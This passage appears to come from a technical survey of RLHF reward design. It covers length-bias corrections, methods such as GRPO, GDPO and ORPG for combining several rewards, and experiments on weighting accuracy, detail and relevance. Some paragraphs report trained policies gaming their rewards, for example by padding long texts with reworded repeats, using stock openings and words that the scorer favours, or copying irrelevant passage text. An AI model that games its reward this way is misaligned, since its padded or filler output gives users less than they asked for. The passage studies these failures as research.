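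Most of these methods are meant to produce a score unrelated to length, but some requests call for a long answer. A user who asks for a full explanation of a contract will probably prefer 800 words to 80, and a reward that ignores length can miss part of what makes the longer answer better. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction of the fitted curve, but the same fraction applies to every request.

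Adaptive correction sets the amount for each request. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, start from ODIN's two heads and add another that reads only the request and produces a weight, g:

reward = quality score + g(request) × length score

Suppose a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, and a short one has 1.2 and 0.5. If g, the weight on the length score, is 0.5, the long answer gets the higher reward, 2.0 to 1.45. If g is 0, the short one does, 1.2 to 1.0. The model learns g from the same comparisons as the other two scores, so nobody has to label requests by the length they need.

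Bu and colleagues compared this with other methods on WebGPT. "Balanced data" in the table refers to the rebalancing of preference pairs that Singhal and colleagues tried.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
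| Adaptive correction | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Reward models trained on balanced data or with ODIN lost so much of their length preference that they often rejected longer answers people had liked. Adaptive correction kept more of that preference. PPO lengthened the policy's answers by 32% with the standard reward model, 15% with adaptive correction and 4% with ODIN. GPT-4o judged the adaptive policy better than the standard one on 37% of questions and worse on 28%. It judged the ODIN policy better than the standard one on 28% and worse on 31%.

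However, the uncorrected reward model was more accurate on the Stack data (60.7% to 59.1%) and with two other base models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. Bu and colleagues label pairs "length-sensitive" when the longer answer won, regardless of whether the request called for a long answer. Raters may have chosen some of those answers because they were padded, in which case g would learn the raters' bias as if it were a real need for length. Better evidence comes from four discussion forums, on academia, cooking, baking and law, where the corrected model's reliance on length followed the differences in human ratings more closely than ODIN's did.

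A learned preference for length can't satisfy an instruction such as "at most 100 words". Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that ordinary reward models may make little use of the request. When they replaced each request with "empty prompt", six reward models still preferred the same answer in 88% to 92% of pairs. With a request taken from another example, the figure was 85% to 90%. A reward model that hardly uses the request is unlikely to enforce a length limit stated in it.

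The response-conditioned method adds length instructions to existing preference data and trains the reward model to separate preferences about content from requirements about length. For example, a 120-word answer satisfies "at most 150 words" but breaks "at most 100 words", so the model must compare the answer's length with the instruction to score both cases correctly. The same approach works with DPO. If the limit is an exact number, a program can also count the words and supply a separate reward.

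### Choosing a correction

The best choice depends on what the tests have shown and on whether the developer can retrain the reward model:

| Situation | Correction to try | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises steadily with length, and retraining isn't possible | A small fixed penalty, set separately for each reward model | Whether brief wrong answers now beat full correct ones |
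| The effect of length bends, or the reward model penalises length | Post-hoc calibration, fitted within questions where possible | Whether it has created the opposite bias |
| The developer can retrain, and the existing labels are sound | FiMi-RM, or ODIN as a simpler version | How often the longer answer wins within each question |
| The reward model can't tell detail from padding | Counterfactual pairs | Whether the rewrites kept the facts, and whether the model can judge content at equal length |
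| Several surface features affect the score, and retraining isn't possible | Fixing neurons at scoring time | Whether the length bias has changed at all |
| DPO trains directly on labelled pairs | The length-regularised loss | Whether answers have lost facts as well as words |
| The right length depends on the request | Adaptive correction | Accuracy for each type of request, against the uncorrected model |
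| Users state a length | Response-conditioned training, or a word count | Whether the score changes when only the stated limit changes |

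## Combining separate rewards into one training signal

A developer with sound rewards for coherence, detail and length still has to turn them into a single update. The usual method multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results:

total = w₁ × reward₁ + w₂ × reward₂ + ...

A reward's influence depends on more than its weight, so equal weights don't give the rewards equal influence. It also depends on how much the reward's scores vary among answers to the same question, and on how they vary with the other rewards' scores.

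### Spread and influence

Suppose a developer scores coherence from 0 to 1 and detail from 0 to 100, and gives both a weight of 1:

| Answer | Coherence | Detail | Total | GRPO advantage | Normalised separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50 | 50.9 | +0.04 | +1 |
| B | 0.5 | 60 | 60.5 | +0.98 | +1 |
| C | 0.1 | 40 | 40.1 | −1.02 | −2 |

If detail were the only reward, the GRPO advantages would be 0, +1 and −1. Adding coherence changes each by at most 0.04, even though A is almost perfectly coherent and C is barely readable.

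Putting both rewards on the same scale doesn't solve this. If the developer divides detail by 100, its scores become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which vary less than the coherence scores. Coherence then dominates, and the advantages become +0.87, +0.22 and −1.09. A reward's influence depends on its weight and the spread (standard deviation) of its scores within the group. When two rewards are unrelated, each one's share of the variance in the total is proportional to (weight × spread)². With equal weights, a coherence spread of 0.4 and the original detail spread of 10, detail accounts for 99.8% of the variance.

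A weight of 25 on coherence would balance these two spreads. But the spread differs from question to question and usually shrinks as the policy improves on a reward, so no fixed weight keeps the balance. Coherence is especially likely to have too little influence. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, for example, almost every answer scored near the top of the coherence scale.

### How GRPO's normalisation loses information

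GRPO can also erase differences between totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with two yes-or-no rewards and two answers. In one group, the worse answer meets neither requirement and the better answer meets one. In another, the better answer meets both. GRPO processes them as follows:

1. Add the rewards. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in the other.
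2. Subtract the group's average. This gives −0.5 and +0.5, and −1 and +1.
3. Divide by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.71 for the totals 0 and 1, and 1.41 for 0 and 2.

Both groups end up with advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so the policy learns no more from an answer that meets both requirements than from one that meets a single requirement. (These standard deviations divide by n − 1. Dividing by n, as in the earlier GRPO examples, would give −1 and +1 in both groups.)

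GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, normalises each reward separately and then adds the resulting advantages:

| Worse answer meets | Better answer meets | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | one | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| neither | both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| one | both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO then normalises the advantages again across the whole batch, the set of questions used for one update. This stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards, but keeps the two-to-one ratio between groups. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

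GDPO doesn't recover a signal from rewards that directly oppose each other, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does. Their example has three answers with equal total rewards, two that meet only the first requirement and one that meets only the second. The first reward gives these answers advantages of +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, and the second gives −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15. The two advantages sum to zero for every answer, as with GRPO.

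Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model answers a request by choosing a software function and filling in its parameters. One reward scored the call's correctness from −3 to 3, and the other gave 1 for the right output format and 0 otherwise. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four answers per question, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. The figures are averages over five runs:

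| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the divisor | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead is consistent but modest, and it shrinks with the larger model. Liu and colleagues also report generally better results in mathematics, where they rewarded answers for being correct and for being short.

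The version of GRPO that skips the division also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from 0 and 2, yet it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The difference in spread may also have contributed, because without the divisor, a group that differs only in format produces advantages below 1, while a group that differs in correctness can produce advantages of up to 4.5. The divisor at least enlarges the format signal in groups where the answers are equally correct.

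Separate normalisation also enlarges meaningless differences between scores. Coherence scores of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79 become 0, +1 and −1, as would scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. If the judge can't reliably tell 0.80 from 0.81, GDPO turns its errors into a training signal as large as one from real differences. Raters of coherence in HelpSteer2 agreed with each other only moderately, so this is a real risk for a reward built on such ratings.

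### When rewards pull against each other

GRPO's divisor also depends on how the rewards vary together. For two rewards with spreads s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

√(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)

If both spreads are 1, this simplifies to √(2 + 2ρ):

| Correlation | Divisor | Advantage from a 0.2-point scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
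| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Rewards for detail and brevity can easily be strongly negatively correlated. An answer that gains a point for detail then loses about a point for brevity, so the answers' totals hardly differ. GRPO divides the small remaining differences by 0.45 instead of 1.41, which magnifies them about threefold. Some of these differences are real, such as the advantage of an answer that is unusually informative for its length, but scoring errors grow by the same factor. GDPO doesn't rescale each question's total, so a question on which the rewards largely cancel has less effect on the update.

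Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, consider the link between correlation and the divisor useful because, when two rewards largely repeat each other, a larger divisor keeps the policy from counting the same signal twice. This argument is convincing for overlapping rewards but less so for opposed ones, where scoring errors may make up much of the difference that remains in the combined reward.

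In GRPO, one reward with a wide spread can determine the divisor used to compute advantages, which CorrGRPO is designed to prevent. In an example with three rewards, one supplies 91% of the variance behind the divisor. CorrGRPO keeps the total in the numerator but calculates the divisor from the correlations alone, as if every reward had a spread of 1. In the example, this lowers the divisor from 3.94 to 2.32 and makes every advantage 1.7 times as large.

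Since all answers to a question get the same multiplier, CorrGRPO changes how much each question counts in the batch but not which answers training favours. Detail would still dominate in the table with answers A, B and C. CorrGRPO is also sensitive to reward scale. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes its advantages ten times as large but leaves GRPO's unchanged.

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with seven rewards, ranging from valid syntax to passing every test. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its average pass rate on four benchmarks was 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO, 47.3% for GRPO and 47.6% before training. CorrGRPO also had the highest average at three smaller model sizes. Putting its divisor into GDPO's final step didn't help, and the average went from 48.9% to 48.2%. A large change was unlikely because the divisor there only scales every advantage in a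 batch by the same factor.

### Length against coherence in LongWriter-Zero

Rewards for length and coherence conflict most clearly in very long texts, where a policy can reach 3,000 words by developing an argument or by repeating it. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on requests for long texts, using three rewards and GRPO without a KL penalty.

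For the length reward, another model reads each request and predicts a suitable range of word counts. If the user asks for a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300. The reward is:

- 1 inside the range
- length / lower limit, if the text is too short
- (maximum − length) / (maximum − upper limit), if the text is too long

The formula penalizes texts that are too long less than texts that are too short. If the maximum is 12,000 words, a 1,000-word essay scores 0.37 and a 5,000-word essay scores 0.80, although both miss the range by 1,700 words.

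To score writing quality, Wu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The model gives a single combined score for fluency, coherence and helpfulness, and doesn't check facts in detail. The third reward checks the output format and penalises passages that repeat each other. Wu and colleagues included this penalty because a policy can easily reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

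They normalise each reward within the group and average the three advantages, much as GDPO's first steps do. A group of two drafts shows why the repetition penalty matters. One draft is coherent but too short, and the other reaches the target length by repeating itself:

| Advantage | Short and coherent | Long and repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Writing quality | +0.71 | −0.71 |
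| Format, without the repetition penalty | 0 | 0 |
| **Average without the penalty** | **0** | **0** |
| Format, with the repetition penalty | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| **Average with the penalty** | **+0.24** | **−0.24** |

Without the penalty, the length and quality rewards cancel, however much better the coherent draft is. Adding the penalty gives the coherent draft the higher combined reward. If the group also contained a draft that was both long and coherent, that draft would do well on all three rewards.

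Scores for length and writing quality both rose during training. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests, the model's Elo rating (calculated from its wins and losses against other models) rose from about 200 to more than 600. Wu and colleagues then had the model plan before writing, and finally added extra pretraining on books and reports:

| Version | Arena-Write rating | Meeting length requirements (1–10) |
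|---|---|---|
| Three rewards only | 668 | 7.0 |
| With planning | 1,221 | 7.4 |
| With planning and extra pretraining | 1,447 | 8.5 |

The ratings and the length scores rose together, so some of the apparent conflict between length and quality came from the model's limited ability, and a more capable model moved the Pareto front. These experiments didn't test removing individual rewards, so it's unclear how much the repetition penalty or the averaging contributed.

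The model's Arena-Write ratings may be inflated because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is also the base of Wu and colleagues' writing reward model. But the final version also beat six other models on a separate set of requests with GPT-4.1 as the judge, with win rates above 62%. Human judges compared it with two of those models and preferred it as well.

Wu and colleagues found that even with the repetition penalty, the model sometimes padded its texts with slightly reworded copies of earlier passages, which were harder to detect. This is an example of bias substitution, in which removing one fault from a reward leads training to exploit a related one. The model also learned stock openings such as "Early morning..." and added sophisticated-sounding words, because the writing reward model scored them highly.

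### Less weight on mastered rewards

GDPO gives every reward the same influence even when the policy has almost nothing left to learn from one of them. Suppose a policy gives 16 answers to a mathematics question. Eight are correct, and 15 are within the length limit. The one overlong answer is correct. The advantages below leave out the final normalisation across the batch:

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | Saturation-aware weights |
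|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and within the limit | +1.10 | +1.22 | +0.61 |
| Correct but too long | −0.85 | −2.78 | +0.11 |
| Wrong but within the limit | −0.85 | −0.72 | −0.54 |

GRPO gives the overlong correct answer the same advantage as the short wrong answers, while GDPO gives it a much lower one. GDPO divides by the spread of the length reward, which is small because only one answer in 16 breaks the limit, so that answer gets a length advantage of −3.75.

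The last column uses a method from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. It normalises each reward separately, like GDPO, and then multiplies each reward's weight by

(1 − saturation)^γ

Saturation is the average reward across the batch, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible reward) to 1 (the highest). The exponent γ sets how strongly the method responds to saturation. If the batch has the same averages as this question, saturation is 0.94 for length and 0.5 for correctness. With γ at 0.75, correctness gets almost five times as much weight as length, and the overlong correct answer gets a positive advantage.

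Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correct and short answers, then tested it on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW, weights based on how much rewards vary | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weights | 49.9% | 856 |

The method was 7.3 points more accurate than GDPO, but its answers were 76% longer, so the two mainly differ in how they balance accuracy and length. The comparison with SAW is fairer because the answer lengths match. The method leads SAW by 2.5 points, while results from different training runs typically varied by about 2 points. In separate experiments, its answers exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO's in 10 of 15 comparisons, though never more than 1.7% of the time.

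The method protects a mastered reward from declining again only by raising its weight once its average falls. The method also assumes that a low average leaves room for improvement. If a faulty judge never scores coherence above 0.6, the method keeps giving coherence a high weight even when the policy can't improve it.

### Separate gradients and separate policies

Other methods keep the rewards separate for longer. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates one gradient per reward and combines the gradients instead of the advantages. A gradient is the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters that would raise a score fastest.

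When two gradients are compatible, ORPG reduces the imbalance between them. Suppose the harmlessness gradient is nine times as large as the helpfulness gradient, so that they contribute to a plain sum in a ratio of 9 to 1. ORPG also forms a combination based on the square roots of their sizes, which has a ratio of 3 to 1. It then moves part of the way from the plain sum towards that combination, and further if the gradients point in similar directions. When the gradients conflict, ORPG removes the part of each that opposes the other. A developer can also protect one gradient and adjust only the other.

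Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to be both helpful and harmless, then removed parts of the method in turn:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |
| ORPG without balancing compatible gradients | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| ORPG without handling conflicts | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Plain sum of the separate gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |

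Most of the gain comes from balancing gradients that already agree, because they were compatible for most of the training. Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict less than detail and brevity do. The same reward models seem to have supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, so some of the improvement could be overoptimisation.

PRISM keeps the rewards separate during both training and generation. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, 2026) train one policy for each reward and a shared negative policy, which learns what answers look like when they fail on any reward. All the policies use the same model, but each has its own learned prefix. At every token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for each possible next token and subtracts a fraction of the negative policy's score.

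PRISM's benefit varied widely between models. Liang and colleagues rewarded correct answers and a required format on science questions, and combined the results into an overall score. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PRISM scored 62.7, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 69.3, compared with 68.7 for GRPO, the best alternative. Most of the DeepSeek model's gain came from format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that model used the required format 81% of the time with PRISM and 26% with GDPO, while its accuracy was 33% with PRISM and 28% with GDPO.

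Liang and colleagues also report an eight-point gain for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but one of the averages behind it doesn't match its components. Recalculating that average in the same way as the others reduces the gain to about 2.6 points. PRISM also takes a lot of memory and computation to run, and both grow with the number of policies. With three rewards, each token requires four sets of calculations instead of one.

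### Learning from conflicting answers

A method called GD²PO drops any answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another, since the two signals would partly cancel. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, argue that this wastes information. Take four answers with an average of 0.5 on both rewards:

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0.4 |
| X | 1 | 0.2 |
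| Y | 0 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0 | 0.6 |

All four answers are above average on one reward and below average on the other, so the filter drops the whole group. Yet W is as correct as X and shorter, and Y is shorter than Z and no less correct. GPDPO still leaves the conflicting answers out of the ordinary update, but it adds a loss, similar to DPO's, that trains the policy to prefer W to X and Y to Z. It does not rank W against Y, because each is better on one reward.

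Xu and colleagues examined the answers the filter dropped in a tool-calling task. With two rewards, 23% of the dropped answers contained exactly the right tool call, and 88% were clearly better or worse than at least one other answer in the group. With three rewards, the figures were 27% and 87%. The filter's decisions also depended on chance. When they kept an answer fixed but enlarged its comparison group from four answers to 64, the decision changed 16% of the time with two rewards and 27% with three.

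GPDPO reportedly outperformed GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO on API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, with two sizes of Qwen3. One of the rewards increased with the length of the reasoning, up to 512 words. A correct tool call with brief reasoning could therefore count as conflicting, although a user might prefer it. The pairwise loss has the same fault, since it trains the model toward the longer of two equally correct answers.

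### Where the methods disagree

The main disagreement is about what to do when one reward favours an answer and another counts against it:

| Method | Treatment of the conflict |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Adds the rewards and magnifies the difference that remains |
| CorrGRPO | Does the same, but ignores the rewards' spreads when setting the scale |
| GDPO | Lets the advantages cancel, so the question has less effect |
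| Saturation-aware weights | Favours the reward with more room to improve |
| ORPG | Removes the opposing parts of the gradients, or protects one of them |
| PRISM | Trains a policy for each reward and combines them at every token |
| GPDPO | Leaves the answer out, but learns from pairs on which no reward disagrees |

The experiments don't settle which approach is best, because each paper uses its own tasks, rewards and models. Several of them do compare GDPO with GRPO, however:

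| Tested by | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Programming, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Same | Programming, 7-billion-parameter model | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 33.2% | 42.6% |
| Fang and colleagues | Mathematics | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | Science, 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Same | Science, 3-billion-parameter Qwen | 68.7 | 68.0 |

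GDPO is often better, but not reliably. The two mathematics studies found opposite results, although both rewarded correct and short answers. One possible reason is that their length rewards differed. Wang and colleagues used a reward that fell gradually as answers grew longer, while Fang and colleagues used a yes-or-no limit of 4,000 tokens. Once nearly every answer meets such a limit, GDPO heavily penalises the few that don't, including correct ones, as in the example with 16 answers. Consistent with this, GDPO's answers in that study averaged 1,392 tokens, compared with 1,568 for GRPO. The studies also used different models and training settings, so a direct test would need to change only the length reward.

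## Setting the weights: detail, accuracy and relevance in long answers

Developers have to choose the weights whichever method they use to combine the rewards. The right values depend on what users want and on how the rewards interact in training, so developers usually find them by experiment. They train the same model several times, changing one weight or removing one reward each time, and then check every measure, including those the change wasn't meant to affect. Long factual answers are a good test case because a policy can easily improve accuracy, detail or relevance while making the other two worse.

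### The three rewards in Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, judges parts of an answer separately instead of giving the whole answer a single judgement. Many of the questions were ambiguous, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two men held the office. The model they trained was T5-large, which is very small by current standards, and it received relevant Wikipedia passages with each question.

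Fifteen workers highlighted the errors in about 3,350 answers. Wu and colleagues used these labels to train three reward models:

| Reward | Fault it detects | What it scores | Score | Accuracy against the workers' labels | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 69.6% | 0.3 |
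| Accuracy | Facts that the passages contradict or don't mention | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Missing information | The whole answer | A number learned from pairs | 70.9% | 0.3 |

The same workers also compared whole answers, and a reward model trained on those comparisons was right only 57.2% of the time. Judging one kind of fault at a time was apparently easier for both the workers and the models.

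The relevance reward nominally covers coherence, since workers could mark a passage as incoherent, but only about 1% of the errors they marked were of that kind. The experiments therefore can't show what happens to coherence when its weight changes. To find out, a developer would need a separate label for coherence.

### Changing one weight and removing one reward

Wu and colleagues kept the weights on accuracy and completeness fixed and trained the policy with three different weights on relevance. In the table, relevance and accuracy are the shares of segments in which the reward model found no error:

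| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Lowering the weight on the relevance reward made answers longer, more complete and apparently more accurate, but more of their text was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues suggest that a strong relevance reward makes the policy less likely to draw on the passages, so it answers directly and makes more mistakes.

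Part of the gain in accuracy may come from how it is measured. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in the direct answer, not in the background information. If one sentence of a four-sentence answer gets the main point wrong and the other three are correct, 75% of the sentences are correct. Adding two correct background sentences raises the share to 83%, but the main point is still wrong. A developer should therefore also measure whether the direct answer is correct.

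In a second experiment, the researchers removed each reward in turn and tested the policies on a separate set of questions:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
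| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages, and its answers came close to the 200-token limit. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012, it described the accident, the salvage and the towing, then gave the total cost of the disaster twice. Without the accuracy reward, the policy answered the same question in one sentence, but wrongly gave that total, about $2 billion, as the cost of raising the ship.

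The two experiments also seem to give conflicting results on accuracy. Reducing the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 raised accuracy, but removing the relevance reward lowered it. If the two sets of questions are comparable, the effect reverses somewhere between 0.2 and 0. Removing a reward shows whether training needs it, but the result doesn't predict the effect of a small change in its weight, or vice versa.

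Most of these scores come from the reward models used to train the policies, so they may overstate the gains. Overlap with human-written answers doesn't depend on those models. It was highest at the middle weight, though the three settings differed by little more than one point out of 100. The researchers also read 30 sets of answers and found the expected pattern in 24.

### Why summed scores favour longer answers

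Fine-Grained RLHF adds up the scores of all the segments, so the total depends on the number of segments. With an accuracy weight of 0.5, five correct sentences score 0.5 × 5, or 2.5. Ten sentences with two errors score 0.5 × (8 − 2), or 3.0, even though a smaller share of them is correct.

This may help to explain why the relevance weight had such a strong effect on length. Suppose the policy can add a correct sentence copied from a passage, and the relevance model rejects both halves of it:

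| Weight on relevance | From accuracy | From relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Adding the irrelevant sentence raises the reward when the weight is below 0.25. Real training also includes the completeness reward and the KL penalty, so the actual threshold would differ.

A developer could remove this effect by dividing each sum by the number of segments. But one correct sentence would then score as well as ten, so training would not encourage detail unless another reward did.

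### Accuracy, detail and relevance at Meta

A more recent experiment has a separate reward for detail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta paper that first appeared in 2025, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before giving long factual answers. During training, another model split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The reward was

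reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

Here T is the number of claims and F is the number of those claims that the search results support. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures accuracy, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

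The third term is meant to discourage answers that are accurate and detailed but mostly irrelevant, like one the researchers saw in an early run. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model generated an answer that identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer about having few details of his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained the model with five combinations of weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged the win rates against the untrained model:

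| Rewards | λ | μ | Supported share of claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
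| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at the supported share and the number of supported claims would choose the combination of accuracy with a little detail, which has the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues found that many of the additional facts in its answers were true but general and had little bearing on the question.

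Rewarding detail lowered the win rate less when the relevance reward was present. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 lowered it by 6.6 points without the relevance reward and by 2.6 points with it. But the policy also added fewer facts with the relevance reward, and the loss per added fact was similar, at about 0.8 and 0.7 points. The relevance reward may therefore have worked mostly by limiting how many facts the policy added.

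Raising λ further, from 0.01 to 0.1, left the share of supported claims almost unchanged. But each answer gained 4.2 unsupported claims along with 11.4 supported ones, so a reader would see a third more errors. When any error in an answer could do harm, the number of errors matters as much as the percentage.

Chen and colleagues consider a λ of either 0 or 0.01 reasonable when μ is 0.1, and use 0 for their main model. The evidence for the difference between the two is weak. When λ is 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.002 to the reward, a surprisingly small bonus to have changed the answers so much. The table gives one result per setting, and some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. The study also had no human judges, because checking a long answer by hand would have cost about $4.

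### Finding the detail weight at which two answers tie

Comparing two answers to the same question can show what a weight implies before any training. In this example, which leaves out the relevance term, the short answer makes five claims, all supported, and the long one makes 25, of which 20 are supported.

| λ | Short answer (5 of 5) | Long answer (20 of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.769 |
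| 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.800 |
| 0.051 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | 1.013 | 1.074 |

The long answer scores 0.064 points lower on accuracy, but its logarithmic term is 1.253 higher. The two answers therefore tie when λ is 0.064 / 1.253, or about 0.051. Training favours the short answer, with its five certain facts, when λ is below that value, and the long answer, with 20 facts and five errors, when λ is above it. A developer can find out whether λ should be above or below 0.051, at least for questions like this one, by asking users which answer they prefer.

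The same calculation applies to the tradeoff between detail and relevance. Winning the relevance comparison adds 0.1 to the reward. When λ is also 0.1, a policy can gain the same amount by multiplying 1 + F by about 2.7, for example by going from 10 supported facts to 29. When λ is 0.01, the multiple is about 22,000, so no answer could add enough facts to make up for losing the comparison. This fits the table: with the relevance reward present, the win rate dropped below 50% only at the higher detail weight.

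The accuracy term also favours detail. Because of the 1 in the denominator, an answer with one supported claim scores 0.5, one with five scores 0.83 and one with 20 scores 0.95, although all three are fully accurate. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the reward therefore favours more claims even when λ is 0. This may be one reason the policy trained only for accuracy gave more supported facts than the untrained model.

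Amatya and colleagues also tried to reproduce Meta's results. The supported share of claims rose only slightly, from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual questions, and the number of supported claims fell. They used a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added weights, so they don't treat this as a refutation. Including the relevance term made no clear difference at that scale. Even so, 36% of the biography answers contained claims that were true but irrelevant. In a separate comparison, the method lowered accuracy by about 18 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions need only short answers. Meta tested only long answers, so its tests could not have detected such a loss.

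### An all-or-nothing reward for accuracy

The form of the accuracy reward can matter more than the weight on detail. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise. They then subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving too little information.

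Suppose a five-claim answer incurs the full 0.2 penalty for lack of information and a 20-claim answer incurs none. If each claim has the same independent chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Chance that each claim is right | All-or-nothing, 5 claims | All-or-nothing, 20 claims | Meta's accuracy term, 5 claims | Meta's accuracy term, 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
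| 99% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

At 95%, the all-or-nothing reward favours the short answer despite the penalty, while Meta's accuracy term favours the long one even without a bonus for detail. The all-or-nothing reward starts to favour the longer answer at about 98%. A refusal contains no claims that could be wrong, so it seems to earn at least 0.8, more than all but one of the all-or-nothing figures.

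The results for Qwen3-4B fit this calculation. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were correct:

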